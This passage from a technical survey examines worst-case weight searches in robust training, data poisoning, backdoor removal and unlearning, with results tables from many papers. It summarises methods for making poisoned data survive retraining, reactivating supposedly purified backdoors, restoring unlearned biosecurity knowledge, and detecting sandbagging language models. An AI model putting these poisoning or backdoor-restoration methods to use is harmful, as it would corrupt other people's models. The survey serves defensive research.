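The ascent step therefore finds a model that is bad for the average image rather than for the noisiest ones. The choice of level is also gradual. With $\beta=0.01$, the value in the original experiments, a level whose loss is 1 higher than another's gains only 1% in relative weight per update. Every update includes the ordinary gradient $g$, although the stated objective has no such term. The paper's main text also specifies a round ball but gives the ascent step for a cube. The convergence theorem covers the worst-level loss at the current weights, without the sharpness term.

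In 2023 Huang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with random noise added to most of the training images. About 37% of the images were clean, 6% had noise level 3 and 0.3% had level 5. The test accuracies were, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 93.2 | 82.1 | 75.4 |
| Group DRO | 90.2 | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| SharpDRO | 92.9 | 88.4 | 84.7 |

On the noisiest images, ordinary training reached 78.8%, so neither SAM nor group DRO helped alone, while the combination gained almost six points. The table does not isolate the effect of worst-case sharpness, because SharpDRO's code also adds the ordinary gradient to each update, and standard SAM and group DRO do not.

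A second version of SharpDRO does not need noise labels. It compares the classifier's confidence in each image before and after the ascent step, and gives more weight to the images where confidence drops most. In this way it uses the bad model to identify difficult images. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 images this version scored 84.3%, almost as high as the version with labels. It replaces the maximisation over data with a score, so it is even further from a three-layer problem.

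The gains may depend on a network large enough to fit every image. Holland and Hamada repeated the experiments with a small convolutional network and measured balanced accuracy, in which each noise level counts equally. SharpDRO's balanced accuracy dropped sharply on all three datasets. Emphasising the hardest images makes a small network do worse on the rest, because it cannot fit them all. Their own competing method, which discourages losses far from a chosen threshold and does not need to know the noise levels, did better with the small network, but SharpDRO had the higher average accuracy with the larger network from the original experiments.

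### SAM for the worst group

Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sharpness-aware Minimization for Worst Case Optimization*, reverse the order of the two adversarial moves. Their method, SGDRO, shifts the weights first and then picks the group that is worst at the shifted model:

$$\min_w\;\max_s\;L_s(w+\hat v),\qquad\hat v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}.$$

The ascent step uses the average loss $L$, as SharpDRO's code does. Kim and colleagues chose the average loss to limit the harm to average performance and to find a minimum that is flat for all groups. The resulting problem is also min-max, with a fixed formula in place of the maximum over weight shifts.

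They tested it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background is a misleading clue. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show land birds on land and 1,057 show water birds on water, but only 184 show land birds on water and 56 show water birds on land. A classifier can do well on average by looking at the background alone. These were the accuracies over five runs, in per cent:

| Training | Average | Worst group |
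|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 69.8 |
| SAM | 97.6 | 75.5 |
| Group DRO | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| SGDRO | 93.1 | 87.2 |

Most of the improvement in the worst group comes from group DRO. Adding SAM gains another 0.7 points, about as much as results varied between runs. The two group methods also used a much heavier penalty on large weights than the other two methods, so the table does not show how much of their lead is due to the worst-group objective.

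The curvature measurements are more informative. On test images, SAM lowered the maximum curvature of the loss across all groups combined from 1,430 to 939, but raised it from 2,341 to 2,931 for water birds on land. That group makes up about 1% of the training data and hardly affects the average gradient, so a model can have a high average loss without having a high loss on that group. With SGDRO, the group's maximum curvature was 322, compared with 390 with group DRO.

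When the goal is average accuracy, searching for the worst data adds little to SAM. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) combined SAM with a method that gives more weight to training examples with a high loss. The combination reached 97.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.31% for SAM alone.

### A contrast with min-min-max

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, worked on a problem with two minima and one maximum. A person who publishes photographs may want to stop others from training useful models on them. One defence adds faint noise that makes the training loss very low. A model can then predict the labels from the noise and learns little from the pictures themselves. Adversarial training defeats this defence, because altering the protected images raises the loss again. Fu and colleagues therefore look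 for noise that keeps the loss low even after such an attack:

$$\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_i\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho_u}\;\max_{\|\delta'_i\|\le\rho_a}\;\ell(w,\,x_i+\delta_i+\delta'_i,\,y_i).$$

The model and the protective noise $\delta_i$ are both chosen to lower the loss, so the problem resembles an optimistic bilevel problem more than a pessimistic one. Only the attack $\delta'_i$ raises the loss. The maximum is over images, so the problem contains no worst-case model.

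The attacker acts after the defender has added the noise, so the attacker can undo part of it. If the order were reversed, the defender could cancel the attack. When $\rho_a$ is at least as large as $\rho_u$, the attacker can choose $\delta'_i=-\delta_i$ and restore the original picture. The highest loss the attacker can cause is then never below the loss on the unprotected picture, so the noise achieves nothing. Fu and colleagues conclude that $\rho_u$ should be larger than $\rho_a$.

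The method alternates between the noise and the weights. For each batch, it improves the noise in several steps, then updates the weights once on the protected and attacked images. Each noise step uses projected gradient descent to find a fresh attack, then holds that attack fixed while computing the gradient for the noise. The method also averages this gradient over random crops and similar changes, because without averaging, these ordinary changes to the training images removed the protection. Alternating is sensible here because the weights and the noise lower the same loss.

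The formula replaces the defender's real goal with an easier one. The defender wants a model trained on the protected pictures to do badly on clean ones. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) writes this goal as a bilevel problem, then uses an approximation that trains the noise against random changes instead of attacks. Fu and colleagues assume that a low training loss leaves little to learn, and they compute the noise with a single model. A pessimistic defender would consider all the models somebody might train on the protected pictures, and choose the noise so that even the one that does best on clean pictures does as badly as possible.

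## How well does the method anticipate the worst retrained model in data poisoning?

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. For example, someone posts doctored pictures online, and a company later collects them to train a classifier. The attacker does not control the random initial weights, the optimiser, the learning rate or the architecture, and any of these can determine whether the poison works. Data prepared against one trained network may therefore have no effect on the network the company trains.

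In 2023, He and colleagues proposed preparing the poisoned data against the worst retrained model. In the abstract of their preprint, they named the initialisation and the training algorithm as sources of uncertainty. In the 2024 conference version, they added the architecture to these sources and the word "approximately" to their description of the worst model.

### A worst case for the attacker

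Let $z$ be the altered data, $L(w;z)$ the training loss with those data included, and $Q(w)$ the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack works. In a targeted attack, $Q$ is low if the model gives one chosen test picture the label the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack, it is low if the model does badly on ordinary test pictures. In a backdoor attack, it is low if a trigger reliably produces the attacker's chosen label.

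He and colleagues call the set of models that a victim might get by training on the altered data the poisoned model space. With a threshold $\tau$ for successful training, it is

$$P(z)=\{w:\;L(w;z)\le\tau\}.$$

This is the low-loss set for the poisoned data. Its worst member is worst for the attacker, and so the best outcome for the victim: a model that fits all the training data, including the poisoned examples, and still behaves as its owner intended. To plan for it, the attacker would have to solve

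$$\min_z\;\max_{w\in P(z)}\;Q(w),$$

a pessimistic bilevel problem in which nearly optimal models count as possible outcomes.

Nobody can search that space for a large network, so He and colleagues replace it with a ball around one trained model $w^*$ and search the ball with SAM's ascent step, using the gradient of $Q$. On a straight-line estimate, the attacker then minimises

$$Q(w^*)+\rho\,\|\nabla Q(w^*)\|.$$

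The second term penalises data for which a small change in the weights would spoil the attack. Suppose one set of altered data gives an attack loss of 0.2 with a slope of 10, and another gives 0.3 with a slope of 1. An ordinary attacker picks the first. At a radius of 0.05, the penalised losses are 0.70 and 0.35, so an attacker who uses the ball picks the second.

As a substitute for the low-loss set, the ball has the weaknesses described earlier. For targeted attacks, He and colleagues simplify the problem further by centring the ball on a model trained on clean data. The centre then stays the same whatever the attacker does to the data, so the innermost layer of the problem disappears, leaving a min-max problem. Since the poison has not yet influenced the central model, $Q$ is normally high there, and the ascent step leads to a neighbour that is even harder to fool. That neighbour may be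 a demanding test for the poison, but it does not come from training on the poisoned data.

### Results from 2023

He and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They retrained the victims from scratch on the poisoned data, so a victim did not start from the attacker's weights, and they ran 50 repetitions. Their targeted attack builds on an existing one called gradient matching. These were the success rates in per cent, with two settings for CIFAR-10:

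| Dataset | Existing attack | With the worst-case search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, easier setting | 72.9 | 80.1 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, harder setting | 35.4 | 48.4 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.1 | 86.8 | 24.7 |

With only fifty repetitions, some of the measured gain could be due to chance. If each repetition gave one independent success or failure, the standard error of each difference would be between 8 and 10 points. The gain on CIFAR-100 would then be about three standard errors, and the smaller gain on CIFAR-10 less than one. These standard errors are rough and probably too large, because a rate of 72.9% cannot come from just 50 yes-or-no outcomes, so each repetition must have contributed more than one. If both attacks used the same targets, the error would be smaller still.

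The success rates are averages over retrained models, although the method's objective concerns the worst one. An average of 80.1% means that about a fifth of the attempts failed. If the same poisoned data fooled some retrained networks but not others, the worst case for those data was still a complete failure. The search made failures rarer, which is what an attacker wants in practice, but this improves the average without necessarily improving the worst case. To measure the worst case, He and colleagues would have had to report the highest attack loss among the networks retrained on each poisoned dataset.

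The gains were small when the victim trained a vision transformer. A ball around a convolutional network contains only settings of that network's weights, so it can't include a transformer at any radius. Any benefit against a transformer must come from a more general property of the altered data. Comparisons between architectures also need some caution because two of the paper's tables give different results for VGG11, another convolutional network.

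He and colleagues also tested two changes to the victim's training as possible defences. The first, Mix-Up, blends random pairs of training pictures and their labels, so a doctored picture rarely reaches the network in its original form. The second, adversarial training, had already defeated one untargeted poison, the early protective noise described above. They tested it only against untargeted attacks, and those results do not carry over to targeted attacks, which have to change the label of only one picture.

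### Comparison with an ensemble

An attacker who is unsure how the victim will train can also prepare the data against several trained networks at once. He et al. compared the running time of their method with that of such ensembles. An attacker using five networks has to train all five and compute a gradient for each whenever the data change. The ball search needs less computation because the attacker trains only one network and computes one extra gradient to find its bad neighbour.

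The ensemble has a different advantage, because its members come from real training runs. If they are trained on the current poisoned data, they belong to the poisoned model space by construction, while the shifted model may not. But random training easily misses rare models, as in the search for contradicting models described earlier. If one retrained network in a hundred resists the poison, five independent runs have about a 5% chance of including one. A directed search could do better if it covers a region where retrained networks lie.

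### Did the search find a worst retrained model?

A calculation of distances suggests that it did not. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) trains an 18-layer residual network on data poisoned with the backdoor version of this attack, at a radius of 0.05. Such a network has about 11 million weights. If two training runs ended with weights that typically differed by just 0.001, the distance between the two models would be

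$$0.001\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx3.3,$$

which is 66 times the radius. Networks trained from different random starts are usually further apart than that, partly because their hidden units end up in a different order. Swapping two units along with all their connections changes no output but can move the model a long way in weight space.

A supporter of the method can reply that the search does not need to reach a retrained model. Poisoned data that still work after a small, well-aimed shift of the weights may depend less on the details of one network, and so also work on distant networks. On this view, the ascent step smooths the attacker's loss, much as SAM smooths the training loss, and the improvement in success rates is real even though the victim would never train the model that the step finds. In the example with two sets of data, the second set might do better at a distance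 of 3.3 as well as at 0.05, but the straight-line estimate gives no information about the loss at 3.3.

Replacing the ascent step with a random step of the same length could separate the two explanations, but He and colleagues did not include this control in the main experiments or the appendices. Results from other uses of the step don't show which explanation is right, since random shifts gave part of SAM's gain but hardly helped in adversarial weight perturbation. He and colleagues varied the radius, but a larger radius both widens the search and increases the smoothing, so the outcome fits either explanation.

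Even if the random step did much worse, this would show only that the uphill direction matters. Testing whether the search anticipates the worst retrained model would require a direct comparison. An experimenter could retrain many networks on the same poisoned data, measure the attack loss of each, and check whether the shifted model's loss is at least as high as the highest of them. The shifted model should also fit the poisoned training data about as well as the retrained networks do, because a high attack loss is irrelevant in a model that fits too badly for any victim to keep.

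### A successor for recommender systems

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, applied the same idea to recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or places to users. The attacker registers fake users whose activity makes the system recommend chosen items to real users more often. The attacker does not know which model the platform runs, so they train a surrogate to stand in for it. Xie and colleagues define the possible victims as all models whose training loss on the poisoned data is below a threshold, then replace this set with a ball around the trained surrogate. They describe the result as a min-max-min problem. All three layers are present because the surrogate is trained on the poisoned data and updated as those data change, unlike in He and colleagues' targeted attack.

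They added the worst-case search to five existing attacks and tested each against five kinds of victim on three public datasets, with ten runs per result. The number of fake users was 1% of the number of real ones. The search increased the exposure of the chosen items in all 75 combinations. These are the results for one of the attacks, RevAdv, on a set of film ratings. The figures show the percentage of users who got at least one of five promoted films among their top 20 recommendations:

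| Victim model | Clean data | RevAdv | RevAdv with the search | Relative gain from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same type as the surrogate) | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.83 | 5% |
| BPR | 2.94 | 3.33 | 4.34 | 30% |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 6.42 | 31% |
| SGL | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 17% |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.34 | 15% |

WRMF and BPR both represent each user and item as a list of numbers but train with different losses, while the other three models also pass information along a network of users and items. The gain was smallest for the victim that matched the surrogate, which is expected if the search makes the poison less dependent on a particular model. Xie and colleagues give larger gains in their discussion, 48% for BPR and 27% for WRMF, but these figures match the increase over clean data, which includes the effect of the original attack.

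Many of the absolute effects are small. On the largest dataset, which covers books and 52,643 users, adding the search to RevAdv raised exposure on a WRMF victim model from 0.182% to 0.193%, a difference of about six users. In another test, the attack aimed to promote unpopular films to women but not to men. The gap between the two groups rose from 0.14 to 1.05 percentage points, which Xie and colleagues report as a 600% improvement.

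### Is the victim inside the ball?

Xie and colleagues prove that if the victim's weights lie within the radius of the surrogate's weights, and the curvature of the attack loss is limited, then the attack loss on the victim cannot exceed the upper bound for the ball given earlier, with $Q$ in place of the training loss. The bound helps the attacker only if the victim is that close. They argue that this closeness is a reasonable assumption because recommender models trained on the same data represent users and items in similar ways, but they did not measure any distances.

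Two equally good models can be far apart. WRMF predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying their two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose a user and an item are both described by $(1,\,0)$, which gives a score of 1. Reversing every sign turns both lists into $(-1,\,0)$, and the score is still 1. The training loss depends only on the scores and the lengths of the lists as vectors, so it does not change either. The two models are 2.8 apart, but the radius in the experiments is 0.05. The same reversal is possible for any number of users and items, so even a second run of the surrogate's own training could end far outside the ball. An experimenter could test the assumption more fairly by first reversing or rotating one model to line it up with the other and then measuring the remaining distance.

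One experiment also fits the smoothing explanation better than the idea that the victim lies near the surrogate. Xie and colleagues repeated the film test with LightGCN as the surrogate. Against a LightGCN victim, RevAdv reached 5.32% of users without the search and 6.08% with it. With the search and WRMF, a surrogate less similar to the victim, it reached 6.42%. If the search helped because its ball around the surrogate contained the victim, a surrogate of the victim's own type should have done better, but it did slightly worse.

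The tables behind that comparison contain some unexplained entries. With the search added, RevAdv's average results against WRMF and BPR are identical to four decimal places for both surrogates. The clean-data result for SimGCL is 1.52% in one table and 2.42% in the other, although the surrogate cannot affect a model trained on clean data.

Xie and colleagues also mapped the attack loss around the surrogate by moving the weights along two random directions, and found a smoother landscape with the search than without it. The film model has at least 9,246 weights, one for every user and item. If the random directions were as long as the description implies, the nearest point on the map was about 70 from the surrogate, or 1,400 times the radius. The map therefore does not show the loss inside the ball, but it suggests that flattening the attack loss nearby can go with a flatter loss much further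 out. The smoothing explanation needs evidence of this kind, though this map comes from a single pair of random directions.

When they varied the radius from 0.005 to 0.2, a small radius gave results close to those of the original attack, a moderate one did best and a large one did worse. They attribute the decline to shifted models that no longer work as recommenders. This fits the difference between the two sets, since a large ball makes the attacker prepare for models that no platform would use. Like He and colleagues, they did not try random steps, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on moving uphill. The search lengthened the preparation of the data by about 5% at most, because training the surrogate took most of the computation.

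### Defences tested since

Xie and colleagues tested three defences on the film data. The first detects and removes suspected fake users, the second adds fake users of its own to make the model more robust, and the third trains against perturbations whose size is adapted to each user. The figures are the percentages of users who got a promoted film among their top 10 recommendations:

| Defence | BPR, RevAdv without / with the search | LightGCN, RevAdv without / with the search |
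|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 / 1.81 | 1.86 / 2.59 |
| Removing suspected fake users | 1.21 / 1.62 | 1.84 / 2.41 |
| Adding defensive fake users | 1.13 / 1.54 | 1.70 / 2.53 |
| Perturbations adapted to each user | 1.19 / 1.46 | 1.67 / 2.16 |

Of the defences, the adapted perturbations worked best against the sharpness-aware attack, but that attack still did better against every defence than the original attack did with no defence in place.

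*SAGE* (2026) presents a defence for image classifiers that removes poisoned examples before training. It starts from verified examples and uses similarity to find the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned examples in every test of targeted attacks without a trigger, including gradient matching, the attack that He and colleagues built on. Attack success fell to 5% or less, and the defence discarded less than 2% of the training data. It also suppressed four backdoor attacks. Only one rival defence achieved a significantly lower attack success rate against these, and it discarded so much data that the classifier's accuracy fell below 50%.

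Cleaning the data has an advantage over changing the training procedure, because an attacker gains nothing from anticipating the victim's optimiser or random start if the poisoned examples are removed before training. But the seven attacks in these tests did not include the sharpness-aware one. In a two-dimensional plot of a LightGCN model's users, Xie and colleagues found that RevAdv's fake users formed tight clusters, while those made with the worst-case search were scattered among real users. Such plots can distort distances, and recommender data differ from photographs, but if the search has a similar effect on poisoned images, a defence based on similarity could find fewer of them.

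## Can a worst-case weight search expose and remove backdoors?

Suppose a company downloads an image classifier that someone may have trained on poisoned data, so that it labels every picture containing a certain trigger as an aeroplane. The company doesn't know what the trigger would look like, and it has only a few hundred clean pictures, which are too few to train a new network. The classifier does well on those pictures.

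Ideally, the company would measure the loss on pictures with the trigger, but it has none. The weight searches below raise the loss on clean pictures instead. They rely on the observation that backdoored networks break in a recognisable way when someone shifts their weights.

### Perturbing neurons as a test

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, let the adversary rescale whole neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a constant called the bias and passes the result on. The adversary multiplies the weights of neuron $k$ by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias by $1+\xi_k$, and solves

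$$\max_{|\delta_k|,|\xi_k|\le\epsilon}L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean pictures and $\odot$ applies each factor to its own neuron. An 18-layer residual network has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the adversary has fewer than 10,000 numbers to choose.

Wu and Wang ran 300 ascent steps on three such networks: a clean one, one with a fixed trigger and one whose trigger varied from image to image. At the same budget $\epsilon$, the backdoored networks made more mistakes than the clean one. In most of these mistakes, they assigned the image to the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger.

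On clean pictures, a neuron that responds to the trigger normally outputs zero. Suppose its weighted inputs on one such picture add up to 1.0 and its bias is −1.2. The total is −0.2, which a rectifier turns into zero. With $\epsilon=0.4$, the adversary can multiply the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6. The total becomes 0.68, so the neuron activates and pushes the prediction towards the target class.

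A defender using the search to test for backdoors needs known clean networks for comparison, because clean networks also fail when the budget is large enough. The clean network's mistakes were also skewed towards particular classes, so a defender who doesn't know the target class can't treat such a skew as proof of a backdoor.

### Pruning against the perturbation

The same worst-case model can serve as a training target. Wu and Wang leave the weights as they are and learn a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 for each neuron:

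$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta_k|,|\xi_k|\le\epsilon}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean pictures. The second favours masks that turn down the neurons through which the adversary does the most damage. Each update starts from a random perturbation, takes one signed gradient step to raise the loss and then adjusts the masks. After 2,000 updates, the defender zeroes the weights of every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

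Wu and Wang used 500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, $\epsilon=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.2$. Attack success is the percentage of pictures with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The averages over five runs were:

| Backdoor | Attack success, before / after | Clean accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 99.97 / 0.45 | 93.73 / 90.20 |
| Faint noise over the whole picture (Blended) | 100.0 / 0.46 | 94.82 / 93.44 |
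| Trigger varies by picture, one target class | 98.49 / 0.88 | 93.89 / 92.62 |
| Trigger varies by picture, several target classes | 92.88 / 0.86 | 94.10 / 92.79 |
| Poisoned pictures with correct labels | 99.94 / 3.98 | 93.78 / 92.67 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 94.26 / 0.28 | 93.64 / 93.40 |

Fine-tuning on the same 500 pictures at a high learning rate lowered attack success almost as much as pruning did, but it reduced clean accuracy by 7.0 points on average, compared with 1.5 for pruning. When Wu and Wang left out the adversary and optimised the masks for clean accuracy alone, no mask came close to zero.

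A longer search helped only when the budget was small. For the Blended backdoor, attack success after pruning was, in per cent:

| Budget | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon=0.1$ | 65.19 | 13.40 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| $\epsilon=0.4$ | 0.46 | 1.30 | 5.30 | 31.34 |

At the larger budget, the ten-step search removed 296 neurons and the one-step search removed 233, yet the ten-step search left far more of the backdoor in place. Wu and Wang explain that a large budget makes many ordinary neurons sensitive too, so a stronger search no longer singles out the ones behind the backdoor. As with SAM, the highest-loss model is not necessarily the best one to train against.

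### Fine-tuning with SAM

Instead of removing neurons, a defender can try to erase the backdoor by training the network further on clean images. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined why this often fails. When they fine-tuned a network with the Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data, the attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

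Ordinary fine-tuning hardly moved the weights, because the network already fitted the clean pictures and the gradients were tiny. To find the neurons behind the backdoor, Zhu and colleagues compared each neuron's output on pictures with and without the trigger. These neurons tended to have large weights, but their gradients were no larger than those of other neurons, so there was no reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to change them more than the rest.

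To fix this, they fine-tune with adaptive SAM, which measures each shift relative to the size of the weight. By this measure, SAM's ascent step is the same length even when the gradient is tiny, so the shifted model can have a substantial gradient where the current one has almost none. The step also moves large weights more. If weights of 2 and 0.5 have the same gradient, the larger one moves sixteen times as far.

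On a straight-line estimate, the highest loss within the radius is

$$L(w)+\rho\,\|T_wg\|,$$

where $T_w$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A large weight adds more to the second term than a small one with the same gradient, so the objective favours shrinking it. In the experiments, SAM reduced the weights of neurons overall, with the greatest changes in the largest ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten backdoors on CIFAR-10, again with 5% of the clean data. These are the attack success rates for six of them, followed by averages over all ten, in per cent:

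| Backdoor | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Neuron pruning | SAM fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 93.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Blended | 97.7 | 82.2 | 57.4 | 4.9 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.1 | 93.9 | 26.4 | 3.8 |
| Different trigger for each picture (SSBA) | 97.1 | 90.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 97.9 | 5.7 | 97.2 | 0.8 |
| Trojan | 100.0 | 35.5 | 84.8 | 4.1 |
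| Average attack success | 95.7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 2.5 |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.2 | 91.8 | 90.8 | 92.1 |

With only 1% of the clean data, SAM fine-tuning kept attack success below 5% for every backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it lowered average attack success from 89.6% to 1.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2%.

Neuron pruning did much worse here than in Wu and Wang's experiments. For the wave pattern, it left attack success at 97.2%, compared with 0.28% in theirs. Zhu and colleagues ran it with a benchmark's default settings and suspect that the best pruning threshold differs between attacks. That would be a problem for a defender who doesn't know the trigger and so can't tune the threshold against it. Wu and Wang found that a wide range of thresholds worked for several architectures, but they tested this on networks with the BadNets backdoor.

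The two methods also work together. For the low-frequency pattern, pruning followed by SAM fine-tuning cut attack success to 4.0%. Pruning followed by ordinary fine-tuning raised it from 26.4% to 63.3%, even though the fine-tuning used only clean pictures. Pruning had evidently left enough of the backdoor for further training to strengthen it.

### Purified models can regain the backdoor

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how much of the backdoor remained in such purified models. They briefly trained each one on a small set of pictures, a few of which contained the trigger and the attacker's label, and measured attack success again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a network that had never had a backdoor. Averaged over four backdoors in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the attack success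 rates were, in per cent:

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Purified by neuron pruning | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| Purified by SAM fine-tuning | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| Purified with the real trigger and correct labels | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Min and colleagues call this kind of protection "superficial safety". The comparison with the clean network is needed because any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. They chose so few that the clean network hardly learned it. The purified networks relearned it quickly only because they had kept part of what they had learned before.

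The strength of the relapse depended on the backdoor. In a 161-layer network purified with SAM, attack success after retraining ranged from 12% to 100%. An attacker can also restore a backdoor without changing the weights. Min and colleagues did this by adding small, specially computed changes to pictures that already contained the trigger, which raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average.

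Wu and Wang's test rescales neurons to search models near the current weights, while this one uses retraining to search the models that further training could reach. A purified model can behave well on every picture, with or without the trigger, and still regain the backdoor after a short training run. Running the neuron test on purified models would show whether its results predict which of them will do so.

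### Moving further from the backdoored model

To see why correct supervision worked so much better, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each purified model $w_1$ with those of the backdoored model $w_0$ it came from:

$$w(t)=(1-t)\,w_0+t\,w_1.$$

For the usual defences, attack success exceeded 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half the mixture, whereas for the network purified with the real trigger, attack success stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. The usual defences therefore seem to stop too soon, at a model that behaves well but is still too close to the backdoored model along this path.

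Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), keeps SAM's structure but replaces the ascent step with a step towards the backdoored model:

$$v=\rho\,\frac{w_0-w}{\|w_0-w\|},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L_r(w+v).$$

The loss $L_r$ covers clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. SAM uses the gradient to estimate where a bad model lies, but this defender already has one, the model they downloaded. Training at a point between the downloaded model and the purified model pushes the purified model further from the downloaded one.

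After retraining, attack success averaged 4.6% in the setting of the table above and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and nearly five on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used a radius of 0.5 for two of the backdoors and 0.9 for the others. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose the radius this way. But they report that results changed little above 0.3, and suggest choosing the radius by clean accuracy alone.

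PAM has a more serious weakness in how it reconstructs the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that its method fails when the backdoor's features are entangled with those the network uses for ordinary classification. They return to perturbing the inputs. They look for changes that resemble the backdoor but preserve the content of the picture, then train the network to ignore them. They report that attacks rarely succeed, even after attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

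### Searching for backdoors in language models

These experiments all used image models. For language models, the test most similar to Wu and Wang's adds random noise to the weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) applied it to models that conceal what they can do. With suitable noise, scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark in which a prompt told the model to underperform. Scores also rose for models trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password, but only when the password was missing.

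Such a password works much like a backdoor trigger, but the tester is looking for a rise in the benchmark score. An adversary that raised the loss on the benchmark would lower that score, so a directed version of this test would need a different objective from the clean loss used for images.

A worst-case search can also find a weakness in a model without finding the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) used three gradient-based methods to search for the text that most reliably triggered harmful behaviour in language models with planted backdoors. None recovered the planted trigger, and instead they found generic strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. Simply ranking candidate strings by attack success did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. A weight search that maximises a broad loss could similarly mislead a defender by finding a weakness that nobody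 planted.

Some detection methods need no search. Many people customise language models with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that they share online. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed 20 statistics from each adapter's weights and trained a simple classifier on them. It identified every poisoned adapter in the test set, without false alarms, across three model families. The classifier learned from known poisoned adapters, so it may be less accurate on attacks that leave different traces in the weights.

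### Removing backdoors from language models

Recent removal methods for language models mostly estimate which directions in the weights carry the backdoor and delete them. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, deletes one such direction while preserving those that make the model refuse harmful requests. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) instead installs a second backdoor with a known trigger to displace the unknown one, then removes the second. Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the removal step eliminated almost all the rest.

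The relapse that Min and colleagues found in image classifiers also occurs in these larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied defences to a seven-billion-weight model that describes pictures, then retrained it on poisoned examples. After pruning-based defences, 50 of these examples were enough to restore high attack success. Attack success rose much more slowly after the paper's own method, which deletes the directions the backdoor uses.

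However, deleting directions did not stop backdoors from returning in language-model adapters. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) retrained purified adapters on a handful of poisoned examples. After one pass, attack success returned to 92% to 100% for adapters purified with neuron pruning, NEEDLE and most other methods. The clean base model, which had never had the backdoor, was still at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two. Only the first-pass result therefore shows that traces of the old backdoor remained, because even a perfectly cleaned model would have learned the backdoor by the second pass.

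Fu and Gao's method deletes several directions and replaces them with directions from a harmless adapter. Attack success was 0% after one pass and about 43% after two, well below the clean base model's 100%. The harmless directions must therefore make the model harder to poison again, besides any effect they have on the old backdoor.

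## Can it stop removed knowledge and safety training from being restored in language models?

Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained language model, and safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If a developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, someone else can undo either change by training the model further. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that reversing unlearning can take little training. After unlearning, a model with seven billion weights answered 26% of a set of four-choice biosecurity questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. One training pass over 40 of the removed passages raised this to 61%.

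Testing only the released model is therefore not enough. The defender wants weights from which no short training run can restore the removed knowledge. The candidates for the worst-case model are the models that further training could reach. Fan and colleagues replace this set with a ball around the current weights and search it with SAM's ascent step.

### Turning the attacker's goal into a maximisation

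Ordinary unlearning minimises a sum of two losses:

$$\min_w\;L_f(w)+\lambda L_r(w).$$

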